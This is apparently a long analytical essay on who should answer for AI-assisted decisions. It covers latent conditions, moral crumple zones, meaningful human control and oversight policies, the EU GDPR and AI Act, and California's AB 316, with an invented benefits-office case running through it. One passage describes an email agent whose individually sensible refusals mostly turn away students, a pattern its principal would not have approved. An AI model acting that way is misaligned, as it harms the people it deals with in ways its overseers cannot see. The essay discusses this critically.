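The psychologist James Reason made a similar argument about accidents in industry and medicine. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts a "person approach", which blames the individual who made the mistake, with a "system approach", which looks at the conditions under which people work. At Chernobyl, the operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. An inquiry that took the person approach might stop there. Reason traces such acts back to what he calls latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers introduce into a system through their decisions. Because these weaknesses exist before an accident, people can look for them and repair them in time.

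Reason adds that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken but need not be. Finding such a condition identifies someone a forum can question, but it does not show that this person did anything wrong.

Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open and close. An accident happens when the holes line up. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, this image draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action, so it fits a quota of 60 files badly. Somebody chose that number, and it applies all day to every caseworker, so the quota should be easier to assign to a person than many industrial hazards.

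Accountability for other conditions is harder to assign. The score may appear first because the supplier's software came that way and nobody at the office discussed it. Staff may have learned from one another to ask for inconsistencies. The caseworker who signs the decision also typed the prompt, and so set some of the conditions. Even formal duties can be unclear. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, argues that hospitals and their suppliers don't always clearly divide responsibility for designing, buying, testing, monitoring and correcting clinical AI, and calls the result an "accountability vacuum".

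The second step, as stated, is therefore false for some conditions. It becomes much more plausible if it is about who had the power to change a condition, whether or not anybody chose it. For example, somebody could have moved the score to the bottom of the screen. If nobody at the office knows who could have, its director should have to explain why nobody knows.

The harder problem is that managers also work under conditions set by others. Suppose 60 new claims arrive each day for every caseworker, and the ministry won't pay for more staff. If a proper reading takes 12 minutes, as in the earlier example, each caseworker can properly read 40 claims a day, which leaves 20 unread. After 220 working days, each has a backlog of 4,400 claims. Somebody who applied then would wait 110 working days, or about five months, for a decision.

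Each person in the chain can answer for the choices they had. An operations manager might reasonably say that hasty reading under the quota was a lesser evil than a backlog. That could be a good justification, but the caseworker can't give it, because the caseworker didn't make that choice. The manager can't answer for the ministry's budget, but could have told the ministry how many files staff were not reading properly, or decided openly which kinds of claim needed a full reading.

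### Moral crumple zones

Blame often falls instead on the person with the least room to act. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the cooling water, and a relief valve jammed open. The operators believed there was too much water in the system, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

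The operators made a serious mistake, as Elish accepts, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout and misled them. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with it. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. A presidential commission described many of these problems but still concluded that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. That may be true, but it might also have been minor if the operators had had a direct indicator of the water level.

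In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down just before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, a preliminary report by federal investigators described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The manufacturer's automatic braking also didn't work while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver may have been watching something on her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. It was reasonable to question her first, but other people had designed a job that required her to watch a car drive itself for hours and then react within moments when it failed.

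In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians operating it. Elish points out that the story became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong, apart from patients who said they were in pain. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when a disaster is sudden and public, before anyone has examined the evidence.

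Elish picked these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often it applies. She examines public blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability.

### Who gets the blame in experiments

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes four online experiments that tested a related idea with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. An audit had found the team responsible for an error, but the text didn't indicate which member had caused it. The team was two people for some participants, and a person and an AI system for others. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible one particular human member was.

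| Who the participant judged | The error | With a human colleague | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Discrimination | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Another employee | Falsified finances | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Themselves | Loans too large to repay | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Another employee | Discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Themselves | Discrimination | 45.3 | 55.6 |

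In every comparison, people held a human team member more responsible when the other member was an AI system, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI system as less free to choose, and so treat its human teammate as the one who could have acted differently. In the experiment that measured these perceptions, the perceptions statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point difference in responsibility. However, participants rated each member's freedom after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted their freedom ratings to fit.

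The averages may also hide a split. In the scenario about falsified finances, answers about two human colleagues clustered around the middle, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The standard deviation was 23 points for answers about a human and an AI system, perhaps because many people still divided responsibility about equally while others put nearly all of it on the human.

For the argument about conditions, the main weakness is that the sliders let participants divide responsibility only between the two members of the team. Participants couldn't assign any to the manager who had paired an employee with an AI system, to the supplier, or to the bank. Anyone who believes that software can't be responsible for anything would have had to assign all of it to the employee. The experiments therefore suggest that working with AI exposes employees to more blame than working with a colleague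 does, but not that people would ignore a manager they could blame. Adding the manager as an option in the questionnaire would be easy.

Other research has found that people readily blame AI systems for errors. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that those studies treated the AI as acting alone, whereas theirs described a team. This could explain why the results differ, but all four of their experiments involved bank loans, and none was preregistered. The events were also imaginary, and an employee who faces dismissal might be less willing to accept more than half of the responsibility.

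### Explaining decisions made elsewhere

Some employees already have to answer for decisions they didn't make. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers for about an hour and a half each. Six were doctors who made the final decisions themselves, with software that flagged problems on scans or suggested diagnoses. Five worked in banking, where an automated system approved or refused loans and the staff told customers the result. The other five, including fast-food workers and a recruiting director, had systems that assigned their work or made recommendations they were expected to follow.

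A banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another recalled two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan. He could only tell the other that he didn't know why. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of a natural disaster or a medical insurance problem. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but it gave them few ways to add it.

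Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because the worker still has to account for the outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the AI system. The customer can question the worker, who can neither explain the decision properly nor change it. Better model explanations would help workers explain decisions, and the bankers wanted them. One asked which "levers" a customer could pull to get approved. But an explanation wouldn't have let the branch managers correct a decision about a bankruptcy.

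The recruiting director had a formal right to disagree, but he said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." That pressure is also a condition of the decision, though it would be hard to find in any written policy. A right to disagree is of little use if only those who disagree have to explain themselves to the team.

Companies can have good reasons to limit discretion. A supply chain analyst in the study complained that colleagues who ignored the system's plan disrupted everyone else's work. A company may decide, perhaps rightly, that coordination matters more than individual judgement. But if managers require staff to follow a system, the managers should answer for its instructions.

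The study can't separate the effects of the role from those of the industry, because it included so few people and each kind of role was found mostly in one industry. Lee and colleagues also didn't interview the executives or designers who chose the systems. Workers can describe what they couldn't change much more reliably than they can say who could have changed it.

### Two tests of control

The third step, that accountability should follow effective control, can be defended on grounds of fairness, as the cases above illustrate, and separately on grounds of prevention. *To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000), a report on American hospitals, warns that blaming an individual leaves the other causes of an error in place, so the same error is likely to recur. For example, if the caseworker were sacked, the replacement would still have 60 files.

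People may have to explain things they didn't control. Ministers, for example, answer to parliament even for errors they couldn't have prevented. Tying accountability to control is more defensible for punishment, which should depend on what a person could have done.

Applying that rule requires a way to recognise control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) contains the best-known philosophical proposal. They developed it for the debate about autonomous weapons but intended it for other systems too. It has two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

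**Tracking** requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to behave differently if the relevant facts or reasons were different. For example, a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The test applies to hybrid decisions as well as to models. The caseworker never opened page 17, which had the tenancy agreement, so stronger evidence on that page would have made no difference. The decision failed to track the most important fact in the file. No explanation of the fraud model would reveal this failure, because it happened outside the model.

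**Tracing** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and how it may affect others, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to earlier choices made by other people.

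They also describe how tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody both understands it and feels responsible for it. The same could easily happen at the benefits office. The developers might put their warning about recent movers in a technical report and consider the matter closed, while the director who signed the contract, and would readily accept responsibility, never sees it.

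Users also have duties under this account. A pilot should check before a flight whether the cockpit systems allow them to do what they may have to do, and designers should make that check possible. A caseworker who realises that eight minutes isn't enough has some reason to tell a manager. How much anyone can demand of users depends on what happens to those who speak up. A pilot can usually refuse an unsafe aircraft, but a caseworker on a temporary contract may lose the job for speaking up.

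Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a thought experiment in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to choose one prisoner to be shot, and says he will shoot them all if Jim refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility lies with the captain, who created the choice. The caseworker's quota is far less cruel but has a similar structure, because whichever claimants the caseworker chooses, at least 20 others won't have their cases read properly.

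The two conditions are better at revealing a lack of control than at showing that a system is acceptable. A system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose. If managers wanted to discourage claims, a process that produced hasty refusals might track their reasons perfectly. It makes sense to count this as control, since the managers would then bear much of the responsibility for the refusals. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the medical literature, found no consistent view of which conditions are essential to the term. Tracing appeared in 17 of the records it covered and tracking in 12. An office that announces its AI is "under meaningful human control" therefore tells the public very little unless it also says which test it used.

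### Evidence before reliance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green proposes requiring public agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. He examined 41 policies that required such oversight. He concluded that people often can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable while its makers and buyers avoid accountability.

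His alternative has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight will work. The public must then have a chance to review this justification, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

Under Green's requirement, a rule that "a caseworker makes every final decision" would no longer be enough for the benefits office. The office would need to test whether caseworkers who have eight minutes per file and see the score first notice when it is misleading. Tracing concerns whether somebody understands the system, but people who understand a system well can still miss its errors when they are busy, and the test would expose this.

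The proposal has drawbacks. A trial takes time, staff may work more carefully when they know someone is testing them, and a result from one office may not hold in another. The proposal could also unfairly favour existing practice, because delaying a better system harms people if caseworkers without AI wrongly refuse even more claims. The office should therefore run the same test on its current procedure and compare the error rates.

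Approval in advance would make later accountability much easier, though it isn't itself accountability in Bovens's sense. If the office had told the public that caseworkers catch nine out of ten misleading scores, a forum could later check whether they did and ask the director to explain any difference.

### Permissions given to agents

Checking each decision becomes impractical when an AI agent takes hundreds of small actions a day. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that much of the oversight then has to happen before the agent acts. They say the person the agent works for should write instructions covering what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask. That person should then inspect what the agent has done and revise the instructions.

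Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. Over a week, however, most of the declined requests come from students seeking supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. The research leader would never have approved of this pattern, but could not have seen it from any single refusal.

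Suppose a manager at the benefits office lets an agent write to claimants for missing documents and close any claim after 14 days without a reply. Each closure follows the rule, but after several months the office finds that many of the closed claims belong to people who had moved and never received the letter. No caseworker signed off on the closures, so there is no caseworker to take the blame. The manager who gave the agent permission is the obvious person to ask about them.

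Baum and colleagues think the manager must answer for this particular harm even if nobody could have foreseen it. They call this "strict moral answerability", by analogy with legal offences that don't require intention or negligence. Being answerable in this sense doesn't mean deserving blame. The manager might justify the 14-day rule, or admit that it was wrong but show that careful people would have made the same mistake. If the manager can do neither, they may deserve blame.

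The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against what they did. Kiener replies by distinguishing that opportunity from an earlier one, the chance to take precautions against that type of harm. A manager who decides when an agent may close claims has this earlier chance, and gets it again at every review. The reply seems right for claims closed by mistake, since that is an obvious risk of letting software close them. It would be less convincing for harms that nobody in the manager's job had reason to guard against. Baum and colleagues limit the duty to harms within the person's role.

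The agent's supplier may also be accountable. If the manager had clearly told the agent never to close a claim when a letter came back undelivered, and it closed one anyway, the fault would lie in the technology. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should put off high-risk uses where no available system can follow such instructions reliably, or let people inspect the results properly. Green takes a similar position.

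Baum and colleagues' account covers a single person supervising agents and explicitly excludes cases where several people share the oversight or an institution is in charge, but permissions in a benefits office would probably involve a policy team, an IT department and a supplier. The account also ensures that someone gives an explanation, but leaves open what happens if the explanation is bad. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written instructions and inspection schedules could end up being only for show, and that inspection takes time the employer has to provide. A manager with ten minutes to read a weekly log of 5,000 actions is in much the same position as the caseworker.

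### Dividing up the caseworker's case

The table below applies these ideas to the wrongful refusal. It assumes that the developers gave their warning about people who had moved and staff needed a supervisor's permission to postpone a decision. The job titles are invented too.

| Condition | Who set it or could change it | What they could have known | What they owe | What the caseworker still answers for |
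|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 files a day | The operations manager, within the ministry's budget | How many proper readings fit into 480 minutes | Reasons for the number, and an honest report to the ministry of what staff can't read | How they used the time they had |
| A fraud score for people who have moved | The director who bought the model, and its developers | The developers' warning | The director: why the office used the score for these claims. The developers: what they did to make sure the office understood the warning | Treating the score as proof, if training had warned against it |
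| The score at the top of the screen | The supplier, by default, and the office's head of IT | Whether refusals change when the score comes last, after a simple trial | The results of a trial, or a reason for not running one | Very little, unless they could hide the score |
| The prompt | The caseworker, and the training manager who offered no better one | That a list of inconsistencies leaves out supporting evidence | A tested prompt and training in its limits | Asking a one-sided question and relying on the answer |
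| Permission needed to postpone | The head of claims | How often staff ask, and how supervisors respond | A way to postpone doubtful cases without a penalty | Not asking, if asking was realistic |

The caseworker appears in every row, but the questions are narrower than "why did you refuse this claim?" One is why the caseworker signed after five and a half minutes when the quota allowed an average of eight. The caseworker may have had a good reason, such as saving time for a more complicated file. But if the day's log shows that the caseworker rushed every file and left an hour early, the quota is a poor excuse.

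The questions the managers must answer don't depend on this refusal. The operations manager owes reasons for the quota even when every decision is right, just as an airline owes reasons for its maintenance schedule when no plane has crashed. Someone must also be entitled to ask for those reasons. The operations manager probably reports to a director who mostly wants to know whether the backlog is shrinking, and a claimant who appeals can usually dispute only the refusal. Until some forum can demand reasons for the quota, the argument's conclusion is a moral claim with no procedure for acting on it.

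### Whether everyone can pass the blame on

The table lists at least seven people or organisations, so a claimant might hear seven explanations and get no remedy. Baum and colleagues reply that holding one person more responsible doesn't make the others less responsible, so two people can each be fully answerable for the same harm. That is a good answer to the philosophical worry, but the claimant still doesn't know whom to contact.

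A practical solution is for the office as a whole to answer to the claimant first, and then sort out responsibility internally. Each condition would have one named owner, who could refer the forum to someone else only by showing that that person had the power to change the condition. Lee and colleagues suggest asking where a system will sit in the decision, and who will be accountable for its output, before an organisation introduces it. Writing down the answers then would also prevent later arguments about them.

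Careless employees might use bad conditions as an excuse, but if responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among people, a manager's poor decision doesn't reduce what the employee has to answer for. Uber's choices about automatic braking did not make it acceptable for a safety driver to look at her phone. In less obvious cases, the office can give the same file to other caseworkers under the same quota, without telling them what it is testing. If nearly all of them find the tenancy agreement, the original caseworker should have to explain why they missed it, but if hardly any do, punishing that caseworker would be arbitrary.

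### Proof and hindsight

It is usually impossible to prove that one condition caused one decision. The caseworker might have missed page 17 even with 12 minutes. A comparison can still give a rough probability. Suppose that 80% of caseworkers miss the agreement when they have eight minutes, and 20% miss it when they have 12. Then the share of those who missed it under the quota, but would have found it with more time, is at least

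$$\frac{80 - 20}{80} = 75\%.$$

The figure is "at least" 75% because a few people might do worse with more time, in which case the extra minutes must have helped more of the others. If this caseworker is typical, the quota probably made the difference. That probability is more than enough to justify asking the operations manager about the quota, but whether it is enough to award damages is a legal question.

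Asking the people involved what went wrong is a poor substitute for such a comparison. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people command one side in a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many for attack. Players saw the final score only after several rounds of decisions. Those who did badly often failed to identify the decisions responsible, and tended to blame one of the two advisers. They then changed their strategy in ways that had little to do with the real problem. This was a small study of a video game, but employees who learn months later that a refusal was wrong will probably find the cause even harder to identify.

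Hindsight also distorts the inquiry. Once everyone knows about page 17, it seems obvious that the caseworker should have opened it and that the manager should have allowed time to do so. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the assumptions behind an accident model also directly shape the analysis. The domino model of the 1930s mostly directs attention to a person's faults, while Reason's model directs it to the system. An investigator who looks for latent conditions will find some in any office, even one that makes very few mistakes.

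The third column of the table is meant to guard against this, because it records only what each person could have known beforehand. The operations manager could have done the arithmetic on the quota at any time. But the head of IT may have had no reason to suspect that the order of information on the screen mattered, and might be obliged only to run a trial from now on. A forum could also ask reviewers to assess several quotas or procedures without telling them which one had led to a complaint.

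### Whether results matter more

A manager might object that claimants want correct decisions, and that if the office makes fewer mistakes with the fraud score and the quota than it did before, it has chosen good conditions. On this view, a forum should look at the error rate and leave the rest to management.

This is partly right, because twelve minutes per file is only an estimate of what good work requires. If independent reviewers checked a random sample of closed files and found that decisions made in eight minutes were just as accurate, the quota would be justified and complaints about unread pages would be much weaker. Good results are probably the best defence for anyone who sets conditions.

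But results can justify the conditions only if the office measures them properly. Counting successful appeals is not enough, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. An average can also hide a group that fares badly. Suppose 3% of all refusals are wrong, but 15% are wrong among people who recently moved. If movers are a tenth of those refused, they account for half of the wrongful refusals. Even if the office has improved its average, it may still owe those people an explanation, particularly if its developers had warned it about this group.

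The error rate also doesn't show what the office should change. If it rises from 3% to 5%, somebody has to find out whether the cause was the model, the quota, the prompt or a batch of new staff, and different people are responsible for each. If a manager wants a forum to judge only by results, the forum should ask for the latest sample of reviewed files, broken down by type of claimant, because an office that has never taken such a sample doesn't know what its results are.

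## What laws, courts and jurors examine

In the invented case, a claimant who wants to know why the quota is 60 files has no obvious place to ask. The law entitles people to ask about some decisions that involve AI, but what they can ask about varies. Some rules deal with the harm that followed from an output, some with the model's logic, and a few with the conditions in which people use the model.

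The table sorts the main rules in the European Union and California. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and the AI Act is its main law on AI systems.

| Rule | What somebody must account for | Who | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code, section 1714.46 | The output: harm that an AI system allegedly caused | Whoever developed, modified or used the system | Applies |
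| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The model's logic | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The organisation using the system | Seems to apply, with a complication |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Conditions: whether people can oversee the system | The system's developer | Starts in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |
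| AI Act, Article 26 | Conditions: the competence and authority of staff, and logs | The organisation using the system | Same as Article 14 |
| Negligence law | Conduct: whether somebody took reasonable care | The person or organisation sued | Long established |

### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Read literally, the article is easy to avoid, because a refusal that a caseworker signs isn't solely automated.

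The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, so she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to list the factors and their weights because it considered them trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

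The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was also worried that people would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information. Under the ruling, such scoring is forbidden unless an exception applies.

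As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observes, the Court took its description of how banks behave from the referring court. Another court would need its own evidence, which may be hard to interpret. Suppose the caseworkers in the benefits office refuse 95% of claims with a score of 60 or more. That could be because they rely heavily on the score, or because the score is accurate and they would have refused most of those claims anyway. To find out, the office could hide the score in some randomly chosen cases. If caseworkers then refuse 90% of similar claims, the score makes little difference, but if they refuse only 40%, it makes a large one. A rule about automated decisions can therefore depend on evidence about how people work, which no explanation of the model contains.

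It isn't certain that the ruling would cover the benefits office. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and an office that calculates its own scores has both the score and the file, so the Court's worry about a gap carries less weight. The introduction to the GDPR also says that a law may authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud. (The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. The Court's rulings interpret the earlier wording.)

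If the office gives its staff enough time and freedom to reach their own view, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and the claimant may lose the right to an explanation that comes with it. Oddly, a claimant whose caseworker accepts every score has a stronger claim to an explanation.

### What an explanation must contain

A person subject to an automated decision of this kind can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15. The Court explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it.

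The agency told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought that she should receive the following:

- the personal data that the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
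- the ranges within which different data received the same value;
- scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice instead required the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, briefly and in terms she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The agency must give this explanation however complex the system is. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the agency thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much CK may see.

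The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. If CK's real assessment differed from the one she was shown, the agency has to explain how it reached the real one, and a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough.

In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act*, Douglas (2025) doubts that organisations can meet such a standard with complex models. He argues that SHAP and LIME only approximate a model's reasoning, so a right to an explanation is feasible only when the model is simple enough to read directly. This is a fair objection to sending CK a list of feature contributions, but it applies less to counterfactuals, because the agency can check them on the real model. Douglas also opposes automating any decision that depends on predicting what a person will do, such as whether they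 will repay a loan, and no explanation would answer that objection.

However, CK can't easily check what the agency tells her. The Court didn't require the agency to give her the comparison scores, so she depends on a regulator or judge to look further, and they may be slow. An Austrian court decided in CK's favour in October 2019, but in February 2025 the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her.

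The explanation also covers only the score. Somebody at the phone company decided how creditworthy a customer must be for a €10 contract, and CK could learn everything about her assessment without learning why they chose that threshold.

### The AI Act's rules on oversight

The AI Act deals more directly with the people who use a system. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, including those used for purposes listed in Annex III. The list covers recruitment, credit assessment and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for benefits, so the fraud score would probably count as high-risk.

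Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias.

Laws rarely mention overreliance, but being aware of it may not help much. The people in Johnson's X-ray experiment had seen the AI system make mistakes and still followed some of its wrong advice. Green's criticism of oversight policies also applies here. A developer can provide an override button, but the benefits office decides whether a caseworker has time to find a reason to use it.

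Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, as far as it controls them, for at least six months.

The article doesn't mention time or workload. A lawyer could argue that staff with eight minutes per file lack the necessary support. That reading seems reasonable, but a court would have to accept it. The logs would probably show the score and when the system produced it, but not the quota. Six months may also be too short a time to keep the logs, since a claimant may take longer to discover that a refusal was wrong.

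Neither article applies yet to the uses listed in Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the National Law Review, the date for these uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. If the caseworker signed the refusal in December 2026, the office would have no duty under Article 26 to show that its staff had enough authority or support.

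The Omnibus also weakened a rule about training. Under the Act, all organisations that developed or used AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood the technology well enough. Now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. EU lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden, particularly on smaller companies. That may be so, but training is one of the few decision conditions that the Act regulates outside high-risk uses.

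### The right to an explanation of a hybrid decision

Article 86 is the closest the AI Act comes to giving the claimant something to use. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't have to be solely automated, so the article still applies if a caseworker signs it.

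The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. In the invented case, the office might write: "Our system gave your claim a fraud score of 60. The caseworker saw the score, found two addresses in your file and concluded that you had made a false statement." This explanation is more useful than a list of feature contributions, because the claimant can reply that both addresses are correct and that page 17 proves it.

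It is less clear whether the letter would also have to mention the conditions. That the score appeared first is arguably part of the system's role. The eight-minute limit is harder to fit under either heading, although it may have mattered more. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights. On that reading, the office might have to disclose the time limit if it was so short that the claimant didn't get a proper hearing.

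It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for listed parts. Article 86 is not in any of those parts, so on the wording alone it already applies. An Austrian ministry's guide, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave the same date before the Omnibus changed the timetable. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. A claimant who asked for an explanation now might be told that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk yet, and a court might have to settle the point.

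### A duty to explain without the evidence

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation must explain a decision, but that this organisation often doesn't hold the evidence it needs to do so. The decision may depend on a chain of suppliers, including the company that made the model, the one that built software around it and the one that hosts it.

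Organisations often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out. According to Jankov and Piernot, they often fail to log the model's version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the settings and thresholds, and any later processing of the output. Suppliers also update or replace their models. Suppose that in September the claimant asks about a refusal made in March. The office runs the claim again and gets a score of 45, because the supplier changed the model in June. Nobody at the office can say where the original score of 60 came from, and any explanation of the 45 describes a different model from the one used in March.

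The SCHUFA ruling avoids some of this difficulty by placing the duty on the company that calculated the score, whereas Article 86 places it on the organisation that used the score. Article 86's approach makes sense for a hybrid decision, because only the organisation knows what its caseworker did, but it needs the supplier's help with the rest. The organisation has the most power to get that help before it signs the contract, when it can refuse to buy a system without version records. A court can order a company to produce documents, as the judge did in the nH Predict case, but few people who lose a benefit or a phone contract will reach that stage of a lawsuit.

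### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section bars one defense in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. According to the text quoted in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm".

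Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A fraud score, a chatbot and an agent that closes accounts all seem to qualify.

The person suing must still establish a legal claim, such as negligence, so the rule doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants keep their other defences, including that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316* records that the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify how it affects other defences and evidence.

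Suppose a patient sues a hospital and the supplier of its scan-reading software over a missed tumour. Neither the hospital nor the supplier can defend itself by arguing that the software acted on its own. The supplier can still argue that the hospital ignored its instructions and gave radiologists two minutes per scan, and the hospital can argue that the supplier concealed how often the software failed. Both arguments are about what people did, so the law keeps the dispute among parties who can bear consequences. It doesn't specify how to divide the blame between the hospital and the supplier, or give anyone a new right to see the evidence.

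### The penalty for disagreeing with AI

In an American malpractice trial, a jury often has to decide whether a doctor took reasonable care. Most cases settle and the rest take years, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment published in 2025 by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed or cancer, then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Each story had five versions. The figures are the percentages of participants who sided with the patient.

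| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it calls normal are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had found the problem. If the AI had also missed it, their judgments did not change significantly unless they were told how rarely the AI missed such problems. Learning the AI's error rates had a large effect in the brain story. In the cancer story, it lowered the percentages who judged against the radiologist by 6 to 7 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of roughly 130 people.

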